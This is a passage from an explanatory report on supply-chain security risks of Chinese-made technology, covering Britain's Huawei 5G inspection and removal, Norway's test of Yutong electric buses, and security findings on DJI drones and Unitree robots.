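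The cap lasted less than six months. The United States had put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, which restricted what American companies could sell to it. In May 2020 the US Commerce Department extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs using American technology. Almost every advanced chip factory depends on that technology, so Huawei would have to redesign its products around different chips.

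This mattered to the inspectors because even their limited assurance depended on knowing the existing equipment's defects well, and much of that knowledge would not carry over to redesigned products. The centre had begun to examine some modified products in late 2019 and had already concluded that it would need to do far more hardware analysis. The sanctions also applied to the centre itself, which was on the Entity List as part of Huawei's British subsidiary and had trouble buying testing tools until Huawei moved it into a separate company in November 2020.

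On 14 July 2020 the government banned operators from buying Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. It attributed the decision to the effect of American sanctions on Huawei's ability to guarantee the security of its equipment, as the IET's *Ericsson to replace Huawei in BT's 5G infrastructure* reports, and did not claim that anyone had found a backdoor.

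For two years the policy had no legal force. In October 2022 the government sent binding notices to 35 network operators, it announced in *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). The main deadlines are these, as listed in ISPreview's *BT Miss Deadline to Remove All Huawei Kit from UK Core Network* (2024):

| Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Install no new Huawei equipment in 5G networks | Immediate |
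| Remove Huawei from sites significant to national security | 28 January 2023 |
| Limit Huawei to 35 percent of 5G access networks | 31 July 2023 |
| Limit Huawei to 35 percent of full-fibre and similar broadband networks | 31 October 2023 |
| Remove Huawei from the network core | 31 December 2023 |
| Remove Huawei from 5G networks altogether | End of 2027 |

The UK government's *Huawei Designated Vendor Direction* lets Huawei equipment serve up to 35 percent of the premises that a full-fibre network reaches and sets no date for removing it, so the policy is not the complete ban that people often describe.

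### Whether the ban was trade policy

Huawei's British spokesman said in July 2020 that the decision to remove its equipment was about American trade policy, not security. Vince Cable, business secretary from 2010 to 2015, later said that the security services had repeatedly assured ministers that Huawei posed no risk, and that Britain had banned the company because the Americans told it to. In May 2019, President Trump had called Huawei very dangerous and then suggested that it might be part of a trade deal. His remarks gave critics some support, because a government that thinks a company is a serious threat to its security would not normally offer to bargain over it.

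The critics are right that an American decision set off the change. Huawei's code was no worse in July than in January, when ministers had read the same unflattering reports and decided that a cap was enough. The American decision in effect created the inspection problem that Britain then gave as its reason for removing the equipment.

The government's stated reason could still have been true, since inspectors who were already struggling would struggle more if a supplier had to replace many of its chips at short notice. But ministers probably had other motives too, including pressure from their own members of Parliament. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, promised an "irreversible path" to removal by the next election, according to ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn*. If the chips had been the only concern, the government would have had good reason to keep the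 option of reversing course in case the Americans lifted the sanctions.

Huawei argued in its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* that the discovery of so many problems was a sign that the inspection model was working properly. This was a better argument than its claim about backdoors, and the Board made it too, in almost the same words. But Huawei got years of damaging headlines after opening its code to inspectors, while competitors that had not done so won its contracts. That may well make the next supplier reluctant to accept inspection.

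### The cost, and the state of removal in 2026

Dowden warned that the July decision would delay 5G in Britain by up to two years. The operators estimated a delay of two to three years and an extra £2 billion in costs, according to the price-comparison site Usave. BT put its own cost at £500 million, according to City A.M.'s *BT boss says Huawei ban cost firm £500m*.

BT missed the end-of-2023 deadline for removing Huawei equipment from its core network. By March 2026, however, it had finished the larger job of removing it from its 5G radio network and had taken most of it out of 4G, according to The Mainstream's *BT CTO says Ericsson and Nokia stepped up after Huawei exit* (2026). Greg McCall, BT's technology chief, said the company had in effect built its 5G network twice. He thought Ericsson and Nokia had improved a great deal, and BT's network still ranked as the best in the country.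 DCD's *Vodafone's UK rip and replace of Huawei kit going to plan* reports that Vodafone expects to finish by the middle of 2027, though the work has considerably slowed its 5G rollout. Tarre (2026), in *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals*, cites a connectivity specialist who links London's weak 5G to the replacement work.

The public cannot easily check whether the operators have complied. When someone asked Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, for a list of breaches by the four big mobile companies, it replied that it did not hold one and that it might refuse future requests on national security grounds (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). Ofcom collects progress reports and passes them to the responsible minister, who decides whether each company has complied.

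### American, German and European choices

The United States never set up an inspection center for Huawei equipment like Britain's in Banbury. A congressional committee advised American companies against using Huawei in 2012, and the largest carriers mostly followed the advice. The later bans therefore mainly affected small rural carriers that had bought Huawei equipment because it was cheap. Congress set aside $1.9 billion to replace it, which proved far too little, and added about $3 billion in 2024.

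Germany moved more slowly and is removing less equipment. In July 2024 the government agreed with the three main operators that they would remove Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE from the 5G core by the end of 2026. In the rest of the network, the operators have until the end of 2029 to replace the Chinese software that manages the equipment, but the antennas and base stations may stay. The thinking is that a radio under German management software is much less of a threat than one controlled by a Chinese system. This approach is cheaper than Britain's, but the radios still run Huawei's own internal software, so its security depends on how well the operators can isolate them.

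A day after Britain announced its cap in January 2020, EU governments and the European Commission published the 5G toolbox, a set of non-binding security recommendations. It advised each country to assess the risk profile of its suppliers, including how far a foreign government could influence them, and to keep high-risk suppliers out of the most sensitive parts of the network. It also advised operators not to depend on a single supplier. By June 2023, only ten of the 27 member states had used their powers to restrict or exclude high-risk suppliers.

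In January 2026 the European Commission proposed making such restrictions binding by revising the EU Cybersecurity Act. The EU could designate high-risk suppliers from countries it considers a cybersecurity concern, and mobile operators would then have 36 months to remove those suppliers' equipment from key parts of their networks. The European Parliament and the member states must approve the proposal before it becomes law. Huawei objected that the EU would be judging companies by their country of origin instead of by evidence, in breach of its own legal principles and trade commitments. The proposal also covers critical sectors other than telecoms, so it could eventually affect connected vehicles.

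### From phone masts to cars

Britain could remove Huawei from its 5G networks by sending letters to 35 companies, which employed network engineers, knew where their equipment was and had seven years to replace it. A country with a million cars from a supplier in a rival country would have to deal with a million owners, many of whom could not afford another car. Stopping new sales and letting the existing cars wear out, as the American rule on connected vehicles does, would be much easier, but it would leave the old cars on the road for a decade or more.

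Network operators also provide some protection that car owners lack. The NCSC was reassured by how British operators had designed their networks, which limited who could send commands to the equipment. An attacker who knew of a flaw in a base station might have been unable to reach it. A car's telematics unit connects directly to its maker's servers, and the owner has no security department to guard that connection.

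Software updates would be harder to inspect in cars than in telecoms networks. Telecoms operators choose when to install new software and often test it first. Even so, the centre had to examine five versions of the same Huawei 5G base station in 2019, because the four operators were running different ones. Carmakers may send out updates several times a year, to many models, each with its own hardware and regional settings. A team of 40 that takes up to two years to reach each product would be inspecting software that most drivers no longer had.

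Binary equivalence is easier to check for neural networks, but less useful. Inspectors can check in seconds whether a car is running the same file of learned settings that they received. But to confirm where the settings came from, they would have to repeat the training, which would be very expensive and would usually produce a slightly different network because of small differences in how the computers do the arithmetic. They also couldn't single out an unsafe function and demand its replacement, as the inspectors in Banbury could.

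Much of a car's software is still ordinary code, including the software for its modem, updates and door locks, and a centre like Banbury could examine that code. Huawei paid for Banbury because a few British contracts were worth a great deal to it. A carmaker would weigh the expense against its sales in one country, so probably only a market as large as the EU could insist that carmakers fund such a centre.

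## The Norwegian test of a Chinese electric bus

Ruter runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, and by late 2025 it had more than 100 Yutong buses. It wanted to find out what data the buses sent out and what Yutong could access remotely, a narrower question than the one the inspectors in Banbury had tried to answer.

In the summer of 2025, Ruter's testers drove two electric buses into a disused mine at Sandvika, west of Oslo, where the rock cut off outside signals. One was a new Yutong and the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. Ruter called the project "Lion Cage", according to Bus-News' *Ruter examines cybersecurity risks in Chinese electric buses*. Tor Indstøy, a risk specialist at the telecoms company Telenor, and Arild Tjomsland, an adviser at the University of South-Eastern Norway, helped with the project.

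### What the testers found

Ruter announced the results at the end of October 2025 in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*. The cameras on the buses had no internet connection, so they could not send pictures to anyone. This was reassuring, because worry about surveillance had helped prompt the test. But a connected bus typically still reports its position and the condition of its systems.

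The more troubling result was that Yutong had direct access to each bus for software updates and diagnostics. The connection ran over the mobile network through a Romanian SIM card and reached the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could, in theory, stop the bus or make it unusable.

Some news reports dropped the words "in theory". Ruter reported no actual shutdown, as EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* points out, and no misuse of the access by Yutong. Ruter inferred from Yutong's access that the company could stop the bus. It also said that nobody could drive the bus remotely. Movia, the transport agency for Copenhagen and eastern Denmark, told the Associated Press that the Norwegian advisers had said at a conference that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus.

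The testers also found security flaws in an update platform run by another Chinese company, whose customers include Yutong. They reported the flaws and the company fixed them. Ruter did not say what an attacker could have done with them, but such flaws are a separate danger from Yutong's own access, because a criminal or a third country might exploit them without help from Yutong or the Chinese government.

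Comparing the two buses reveals little about Chinese and European makers, because the VDL bus had no over-the-air updates. Ruter called it "not that interesting" for that reason. To find out whether the maker's nationality made any difference, Ruter would have needed a new European bus that also took over-the-air updates. According to Movia, the Norwegian advisers said this was not a specifically Chinese problem. Norway's transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet) later agreed, writing in *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026), a consultation paper on buying buses, that such weaknesses could affect modern buses of every kind, including diesel ones.

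### Where Yutong disagrees

Yutong called remote interference with its buses "technically impossible". Only some of the points in its statement, as RSIS summarizes it, contradict Ruter.

| Subject | Norwegian account | Yutong's account | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving the bus remotely | Not possible | Not possible | None |
| Battery and power supply | Yutong can reach the control system over the mobile network | Updates cover comfort, interface and diagnostic functions and do not affect vehicle control | Direct |
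| Permission | Yutong has direct access to each bus | The operator explicitly approves every update | Depends on whether the bus can install an update without approval |
| Data | Some test data ended up in China | Data from buses in the EU is stored in Frankfurt | Possible, since data can be in both places |

The important dispute is over power. Yutong says that its update system has no physical connection to steering, propulsion or braking. But an electric bus can stop without anyone touching those systems. The battery's control computer is designed to disconnect the battery when it detects a dangerous fault, which leaves the motor without electricity. Yutong's statement about propulsion could therefore be accurate in a narrow sense even if Ruter's conclusion is correct. Yutong's broader claim, that updates never affect vehicle control, is much harder to reconcile with what Ruter found.

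Independent engineers could settle this by tracing the connection from the modem to the battery computer and testing which commands that computer accepts. Ruter's public summary contains no wiring diagrams or recorded messages, so outsiders have to choose between two assertions. Ruter's assertion deserves more weight, because it examined the bus with outside specialists and had no obvious reason to find fault with buses it had already bought. Even so, access to a control system does not prove that a shutdown command would work.

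Yutong's promise about permission also offers limited assurance. Yutong could skip the approval step if it is only a company procedure, and might be able to bypass it even if the bus's software enforces it, because Yutong wrote that software.

*Ruter vil kjøpe flere busser fra Europa* (Viseth, 2026), an article in the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, reports that in Ruter's test, data meant for storage in Germany eventually reached China as well. Ruter did not include this in its published summary, and Viseth does not say what kind of data it was. If it was only fault codes for Yutong's engineers, it would be unremarkable, though a customer who had heard about the servers in Frankfurt might still feel misled.

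### Cutting the connection

The Yutong bus's simple design reassured Ruter. Its systems were only loosely connected, and Ruter found just one route between the critical systems and the outside world, so an operator could isolate the bus by cutting that connection. Bus-News reported that removing the SIM card would do this immediately.

One of the testers has since warned against relying on removal of the SIM card. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) wrote in *ITS Norway mener* that the testers never demonstrated this and had only suggested isolating the whole communications module that contains the card. Further tests were due in the autumn of 2026, but they said they already knew that disconnecting a vehicle was not so simple. Signals can also enter a modern vehicle through Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or a satellite receiver. A maker can also build the function of a SIM card into a chip, called an eSIM, which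 may be hard to find. Ruter may be right that the bus in the mine had only one connection to the outside, but a buyer would have to check that this is also true of the next model.

Cutting the connection also has drawbacks. Removing the card would disconnect other systems as well, according to Land Transport Guru, a website about public transport. Breivik and Tjomsland write that operators can track a connected bus, replace parts before they fail and supply data to passenger apps. Security fixes for an isolated bus would have to wait until a mechanic could install them.

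An operator could keep the benefits of connected buses by isolating them only in a crisis, but staff would then have to reach every bus before a hostile command did. By August 2026, 305 of Ruter's 1,401 buses were Chinese-made, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frp krever Kina-stopp for nye busser i Oslo*. Isolating them all would probably take days unless Ruter had installed a centrally operated switch, which would itself need protection from hackers.

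### Delaying and reading updates

Ruter therefore also wants to control what passes through the connection. It said that it could delay signals on their way to the bus in order to learn what was in an update before it arrived, and that it was already introducing the necessary equipment. In outline, such a system works like this:

1. A device that the operator controls sits between the modem and the rest of the bus.
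2. When an update arrives, the device stores it instead of passing it on.
3. The operator's engineers examine it, or try it on one bus away from the public.
4. They release it to the fleet or block it.

The third step is the difficult one. Breivik and Tjomsland write that the maker controls the update process, encrypts it and protects it as intellectual property, so operators have no open access to it. Engineers who intercept an encrypted update can see its source, size and time of arrival, but they cannot read it without the maker's help. Even a readable update would be a finished program without source code, like the Newag software that took researchers months to understand. Ruter has not explained publicly how it would overcome these problems.

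Delaying each update would be useful even if nobody could read it. A government that wanted to paralyze a country's buses would want them all to stop at about the same time. If Oslo's buses received every message a day late, Ruter might learn from failures elsewhere before its own buses were affected. A delay would not help against code already on the bus that was set to run on a certain date, like the code researchers found in a Newag train that produced a false compressor fault. It would also hold up urgent security repairs, so the operator would need a way to let those through quickly.

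Ruter is also developing firewalls, which might let the bus report its position and faults while blocking any incoming message addressed to the battery computer. This works only if the firewall can distinguish the two kinds of message, which may again require the maker's cooperation. The best time to obtain that cooperation is before signing a contract, and Ruter has promised stricter security requirements in its future purchases.

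Ruter compares today's buses to a car from 2016 and says the risk will grow as buses gain driver assistance and then automation. Its chief executive, Bernt Reitan Jenssen, told Bus-News that closer integration between systems would make firewalls harder to build into the next generation of buses. On a simple bus, the operator can block an outside link and lose little more than remote diagnostics. A self-driving bus may need map data, camera images, steering and brakes to work together all the time, so blocking one link could disable it. Breivik and Tjomsland give a nearer-term example, GPS-based speed limiting, which would put software that only the maker controls between the driver and the bus.

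Ruter's communications director, Elisabeth Skarsbø Moen, told Viseth that anyone looking for naivety should perhaps examine Norway's cars, which share more data than the buses Ruter tested.

### Denmark asks the manufacturers

Movia had more at stake than Ruter, because most of its electric buses were Chinese. Its fact sheet, which the City of Copenhagen circulated in *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025), lists 613 electric buses in daily service. Chinese companies made 420 of them, including 262 from Yutong and 131 from BYD. News reports usually count 469 Chinese buses, which matches the fact sheet if one adds 49 from Ebusco. Ebusco is Dutch and mainly European-owned, but it has its buses assembled in China from mostly Chinese parts.

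Movia hires private operators, who choose and buy the buses. The operators have mostly chosen Chinese models because these cost less to buy and run, come with better battery warranties and arrive on time. In 2024 some European buses entered service up to two months late, and Movia fined their operators more than 5 million kroner. Its contracts last up to 14 years, and it cannot require operators to replace their buses partway through. Some Chinese buses could therefore stay in service until 2041.

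The extra cost of European buses is fairly modest. Movia estimated that they would add 2.2 to 4.5 percent to operators' costs, which were 3.4 billion kroner in 2024. Across all of Movia's services, that would be roughly 75 to 153 million kroner a year. For future tenders alone, Movia put the difference at 13 to 26 million kroner a year, or about $2 million to $4 million, according to EconoTimes. This doesn't include the cost of late deliveries, and prices could rise if every city in Europe ordered from the same few factories at once.

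Movia was also unsure whether it could legally prefer European buses. A 2024 EU regulation lets public buyers favor electric buses by origin, but Danish local authorities have limited freedom to pursue foreign policy, so Movia asked the national appeals board for an opinion. The regulation would be a poor security measure because it defines origin by where the bus last underwent substantial processing. A Yutong bus finished in a European factory would count as European even though Yutong could still send it updates, while a bus from Ebusco might not.

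Before Ruter published its results, Movia asked the Danish civil protection agency about Chinese buses. The agency replied in September 2025 that it rated the threat of cyber espionage against the transport sector as very high but knew of no specific threat from Chinese buses and no case of anyone disabling a bus remotely. It advised Movia to consider whether a compromised component common to many buses could allow an attack on all or part of the fleet. It was less worried about some of the data, since anyone with a camera on a public street could record much of what a bus's cameras capture.

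On 16 September 2026 Movia released a review by the consulting firm EY. EY found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk than others, and Yutong's documents met every requirement in the category for software updates. But EY relied on questionnaires and documents, and did not test a bus or offer the assurance of an audit.

Such a review can reveal a careless manufacturer, such as one with no procedure for handling security flaws, but a dishonest manufacturer would fill in the questionnaire just as an honest one would. EY did not contradict Ruter, because a company can have excellent procedures for updates and still be able to use updates to stop a bus. EY itself noted that remote updates and diagnostics make operators more dependent on manufacturers. Movia said it would seek clearer contract terms on remote access, updates and incident reporting. Later that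 month, *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* (Hemmer-Hansen, 2026) reported that the Norwegian test had led Movia to tighten its security.

### Britain and Singapore rely on workshop updates

The British government opened an inquiry in November 2025. Yutong and its British dealer, Pelican, quickly gave a different defense from the one Yutong had offered in Norway. They said that Pelican controlled updates for the British market and could install them only by visiting the vehicle, according to routeone's *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports* (2025). RSIS reports that officials finished the inquiry in January 2026 and agreed that remote disabling was technically possible, but a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Buses* (2026) shows that they were still investigating on 11 March.

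Heidi Alexander, the transport secretary, gave the government's conclusion in a letter of 22 May, which Parliament published on 3 June as the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026). According to a summary on the parliamentary website Beyond the Vote, she wrote that the risk was under control and that Yutong had made just over 600 of the roughly 30,000 buses in England. She relied partly on assessments by the Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves vehicle models for sale. She wrote that the update procedures for these buses met the government's security expectations and required mechanics to install updates in a workshop or garage. Britain had also recently adopted the UN rules on vehicle cybersecurity and software updates.

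Updating buses by hand protects against a sudden attack, because nobody can visit 600 buses in one night. But the letter describes only a procedure, and if a British bus contains the same modem as the one in Oslo, that procedure might be all that prevents a remote update. Examining the hardware could show whether the modem can receive one. Workshop updates also don't make the software itself trustworthy, as Volkswagen's showed.

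Singapore received a similar assurance. Its Land Transport Authority said in November 2025 that the country's 20 Yutong buses, in service since 2020, had no over-the-air capability. In January 2026 the acting transport minister, Jeffrey Siow, told parliament that authorized staff had to update public buses on site through a cable, RSIS reports. The ministry said manufacturers had assured it that existing electric buses could not receive remote commands. It also said independent technical assessments were under way. Those assessments are a better basis for confidence than EY's questionnaires if the assessors can open the equipment. They may be of little use in judging the 100 electric buses that Singapore has since ordered from a consortium led by Yutong for about S$43.9 million, the first of which are due to enter service in late 2026.

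### Norway tries to limit dependence

Norway has gone further than the other three countries in proposing limits on purchases, but it has not banned Chinese buses. In April 2025, before the test, the association of its public transport companies, Kollektivtrafikkforeningen (2025), asked the government for help, saying it was difficult for 15 separate companies to judge national security risks on their own.

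The transport ministry responded with draft purchasing guidance on 19 August 2026. The guidance would advise counties to get a substantial share of their buses from countries that Norway cooperates with on security, to spread purchases across several makers and countries, and to consider whether spare parts might run short. The ministry also asked whether it should set a maximum share for buses from other countries. The Norwegian road authority expects buses from those other countries to reach a share of about 60 percent by 2033 if no new measures are taken.

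The ministry considered it unlikely that Chinese actors would launch cyberattacks on their own country's vehicle brands, though it could not rule out an attack on Norway's buses. Its case for the guidance depends heavily on the risk of buying most buses from one country. That country could also halt services by withholding parts or maintenance, which cybersecurity measures would not prevent. The ministry also worries that an outside attacker could exploit a flaw in one widely used model. Buying from several Chinese makers would reduce the risk from a single flaw, but Beijing could still pressure all of them to withhold parts or maintenance.

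Officials consider it necessary to limit dependence regardless of what engineers learn about making the buses safer. The ministry argues that flaws are hard to find and that buses remain in service for years after a county buys them. It has nevertheless ordered the road authority, in Samferdselsdepartementet's *Supplerende tildelingsbrev nr. 10 oppdrag nr.18* (2026), to study technical protections. The study should help the government understand what data the buses send and whether isolating them works.

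The proposal conflicts with Norway's climate policy. Counties must buy zero-emission city buses, with few exceptions, and the ministry admits that this rule helped Chinese makers gain market share. It proposes a new exemption for security and preparedness, which would let a county buy diesel buses from a partner country if suitable electric ones from such countries were unavailable or much more expensive. The ministry wants this to be rare and warns that a diesel bus from China would be no safer than an electric one. Moen told Viseth that European makers expect the market to work better within two to five years, so the exemption may matter mainly for the next round or two of contracts.

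Guidance is also easy to ignore. Counties can already reject suppliers that threaten national security, but according to the ministry they seldom do. *Krever strengere regler for kinesiske busser* (Solberg, 2026) reports that Sylvi Listhaug, leader of the opposition Progress Party, wants binding rules instead. The consultation closed on 19 November 2026.

Norwegian operators have kept buying Chinese buses. In August 2026, Oslo had 76 more on order, and Yutong (2026) announced that it had passed 1,200 electric buses in Norway. The operator Tide put 235 of them into service in Vestfold county in a single day.

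## Chinese drones and robots: what tests found about the data they send

Ruter's testers traced which of a bus's systems its maker could reach, while some researchers who took apart Chinese drones and robots recorded the data leaving the machines. Most of this work on drones and robots concerns DJI, a Shenzhen company that is the world's largest drone maker, and Unitree, a Hangzhou company that makes robot dogs and humanoid robots. About three-quarters of the humanoids Unitree sold in 2025 went to universities, research institutes and individual developers, according to Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions*.

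### How a traffic test works

To find out what a machine sends, a tester makes it connect to the internet through a computer that the tester controls. The procedure is roughly this:

1. The tester blocks every other way out, such as a mobile modem, so that all data passes through the recording computer.
2. The tester uses the machine normally and also leaves it idle, while the computer logs the time, size and destination of everything it sends.
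3. The tester looks up who runs each destination and compares the traffic with what the machine was doing. If several megabytes leave after every photograph, the machine is probably uploading photographs.
4. The tester tries to read the contents.

The last step is difficult because most modern devices encrypt what they send. A tester who intercepts the messages cannot read them, just as a bus operator cannot read an encrypted update it intercepts. A tester with administrator access to the machine can instead record each message just before the software encrypts it.

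A recording can prove that a machine sends data, but it cannot rule out transmissions outside the recorded period. If a robot sends out a stolen file once every 30 days at an unpredictable time, a ten-minute recording has about one chance in 4,300 of catching it, and a week-long recording has slightly less than one in four. Even a year-long recording would miss a transmission triggered only by conditions the tester never creates, such as arrival at a military base. As with any inspection, a software update could make the result out of date the next day.

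### DJI's drones under test

Most DJI drones have no internet connection of their own. The drone communicates by radio with a handheld controller, and an app on the controller or the pilot's phone connects to DJI's servers. Testers therefore examine the app as closely as the aircraft. DJI offers a "local data mode", which is supposed to stop the app from using the internet.

Several consulting firms have tested DJI drones, with results fairly favorable to the company. Kivu Consulting, which DJI hired, bought four models itself and studied the data passing between drone, phone and servers. It reported in 2018 that photographs, videos and flight logs went to DJI only if the user chose to upload them. Some diagnostic data and an initial location check went out by default, but the user could prevent this. FTI Consulting, which DJI hired in 2020, found that with local data mode on, DJI's app sent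 out none of the data it generated. The same year, Booz Allen Hamilton, working for the drone company PrecisionHawk, found no evidence that three DJI models sent data to DJI, China or any other unexpected recipient.

Idaho National Laboratory reached a similar conclusion in 2019, when it tested DJI's Government Edition drones for the Department of Homeland Security and reported no major concerns about data leakage. But DJI had designed this edition to keep data from leaving, and two of the three models Booz Allen tested were also Government Editions. These results are weak evidence about the ordinary model a police department might buy in a shop.

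In 2020, the French security company Synacktiv analyzed DJI's main Android app and found that it could download and install a new version of itself from DJI's server, bypassing Google's app store and its checks. The app also collected numbers that identify a phone and its SIM card. The American company GRIMM confirmed the main findings. DJI answered that it used the update function to replace tampered copies of the app that ignored flight restrictions, and neither company showed that DJI had misused it. The function still made all earlier tests of the app less useful, because DJI could replace the tested version without any outside check.

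Recording a device's internet traffic can also miss data that the device sends another way. In 2023, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the CISPA research center in Germany showed that DJI drones broadcast their own position and the pilot's in an unencrypted radio signal, which anyone nearby with suitable equipment can read. DJI created the signal to help the authorities find pilots. The broadcast is a privacy problem, and a serious one for a pilot in a war, but it does not involve servers in China.

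Some US agencies rejected DJI's drones even after favorable tests. The Interior Department approved the Government Edition in 2019 after long trials, but grounded nearly its whole drone fleet a few months later. In 2021 a Pentagon analysis reportedly found no malicious code or intent in two Government Edition models and recommended them for government use. The Pentagon soon said that the findings had been released without authorization and that it still considered DJI's products a potential threat.

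These decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the engineers were assessing the product while the officials were assessing the supplier. Only a few officials have accused DJI of passing on data. In 2017 the Los Angeles office of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement alleged, with "moderate confidence", that DJI was giving the Chinese government data about American infrastructure. The office relied partly on an unnamed source in the drone industry. DJI denied the allegation, and none of the published tests supports it.

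### The audit that no agency completed

Section 1709 of the defense act that Congress passed in December 2024 gave national security agencies one year to determine whether equipment from DJI and a smaller Chinese drone maker, Autel, posed an unacceptable risk. If no agency reached a decision in time, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would have to add the equipment to its Covered List. American sellers need the FCC's authorization for almost any device that transmits by radio, and the FCC cannot authorize new devices on this list.

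DJI asked the agencies to begin, but none completed the audit. DroneXL's *DJI takes FCC to court* (2026) reports the company's argument that the government had a year to prove a threat and never did. The complaint is fair, because under this law an agency could get DJI listed by doing nothing, whether it had secret evidence or none. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the drones from the missed deadline. A supporter of the law could reply that the supplier should bear the burden of proof because no test can rule out a harmful update, but in that case there was little point in asking for an audit.

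The restriction was much broader than section 1709 required. On 21 December 2025, two days before the deadline, a group of agencies convened by the White House determined that all foreign-made drones and their critical components posed unacceptable risks. The FCC listed them the next day, along with the equipment covered by section 1709, according to Goodwin's *FCC Covered List Expansions* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury notes that the determination cited surveillance, data exfiltration, supply chains and upcoming events such as the World Cup, but did not mention DJI or Autel. Fear of orders from Beijing cannot explain why a new Swiss drone faces the same barrier as a new Chinese one, so the rule is probably also meant to help American manufacturers.

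Under the listing, companies could still import and sell models the FCC had already authorized, and owners could keep flying drones they had bought (FCC, 2025). By July 2026, the FCC had added exceptions for toy drones, for drones that the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security had individually approved and, until 2028, for drones that were on a Pentagon-cleared list or had enough American content to count as domestic (FCC, 2026).

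On 17 July that year, the FCC proposed going further by banning the import and marketing of drones it had already authorized from nine companies, though flying them would stay legal, according to sUAS News' *FCC Drone Import & Marketing Ban* (2026). A separate proposal would do the same to "military-grade" foreign drones. It would classify the laser sensors that some consumer drones use to avoid obstacles as military-grade, which would affect DJI's Air 3S, Mini 5 Pro and Avata 360, as Space War's *The FCC's August 2026 notice would retroactively pull sales clearance* (2026) reports. Comments on that proposal closed on 2 September. DJI called the change a "total reversal", according to TechRadar's *DJI slams a 'total reversal' from the FCC*, and it is hard to reconcile with what the FCC told buyers in December.

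In February 2026, DJI petitioned the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in California, to overturn the FCC listing. DJI (2026) argued that the FCC had exceeded its legal authority, skipped required procedures and violated the Fifth Amendment, which guarantees due process. It also asked the FCC to reconsider, which may have complicated the court case because courts usually expect a company to exhaust its options at the agency first. In an April brief, DJI (2026) urged the judges not to dismiss its challenge, arguing that the FCC's decision was final and had immediately stopped the company from selling new products.

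The other lawsuit concerns the Pentagon's list of companies that it says support China's military. The Pentagon cannot contract with listed companies, and from 2027 it cannot buy their products through third parties either. On 14 August 2026 an appeals court in Washington ordered a lower court to reconsider DJI's place on the list (Godoy and Freifeld 2026, *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*). The lower court had relied only on unclassified evidence, and the appeals judges found "no publicly stated rationale" for the Pentagon's belief that DJI contributes to China's defense industry. DJI stays on the list while a judge examines the classified evidence for the first time, according to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*. That review may show whether the government has a stronger case than it has published, but it may show nothing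 about what data the drones send, because the dispute is about DJI's ties to the military.

### The tunnel in Unitree's robot dog

The security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found a remote-access program called CloudSail on the onboard computer of Unitree's Go1 robot dog. It started whenever the robot did. CloudSail is a commercial service from the Chinese company Oray that lets people reach machines behind a firewall. Anyone with the right digital key could use it to take complete control of the dog and reach other devices on the owner's network. Unitree did not mention the program in its documentation or give owners a way to refuse it, according to *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), the security group AHA!'s notice of the flaw.

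The researchers were documenting a way into the robot dogs, so they did not report a regular flow of data that a traffic test could have timed. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that anyone who found a public web interface could see where the dogs were and watch live video from those that were online, without logging in. Because the video was available on demand, a recording of network traffic made while nobody was watching would have shown little more than an open connection.

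Makris and Finisterre first reported their suspicions to Unitree in December 2023, through Twitter. They published their findings on 21 March 2025, and within two days Unitree had quietly cancelled the key. The company later acknowledged a security vulnerability and said hackers had illegally obtained the key to a third-party service. It also pointed out that it no longer made the Go1. AHA! still advised owners to disable the program, since Unitree could issue a new key at any time.

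### The Bluetooth flaw

In September 2025 the same two researchers disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth setup process of newer Unitree robots, including the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. The flaw allowed a nearby attacker to take full control of a robot, which could then infect others within range. The researchers found the flaw by studying the setup software and demonstrated it by making a robot restart. They did not report that the robots sent any data to Unitree through the flaw, but an attacker could have used it to install a program that did.

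The researchers contacted Unitree about the flaw in May, but the company stopped answering in July, according to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. On 29 September, after the flaw became public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to take over the G1 EDU, the version for researchers and developers. One of them starts over Bluetooth. The Hacker News could not find any software version that Unitree had confirmed as fixed (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026).

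### What the G1 humanoid sent

The best recording of a Unitree robot's traffic comes from Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that works on robot security. Its researchers gained administrator access to their own G1 and, on 9 September 2025, spent ten minutes recording messages just before the robot encrypted them. According to Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, the robot sent a status report of about 4.5 kilobytes every 300 seconds. Each report contained:

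- the voltage, temperature and charge of the battery
- the robot's orientation, and readings from its joints
- a list of which programs were running
- how much processor time, memory and storage the robot was using

A manufacturer would want most of this data for maintenance, but the robot began connecting within seconds of starting, and the researchers found no notice, request for consent or way to opt out. The longer report, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), describes the receiving servers as Chinese. The robot's settings gave one server address for China and another for the rest of the world, but an address alone does not show where a server is or who can read its data.

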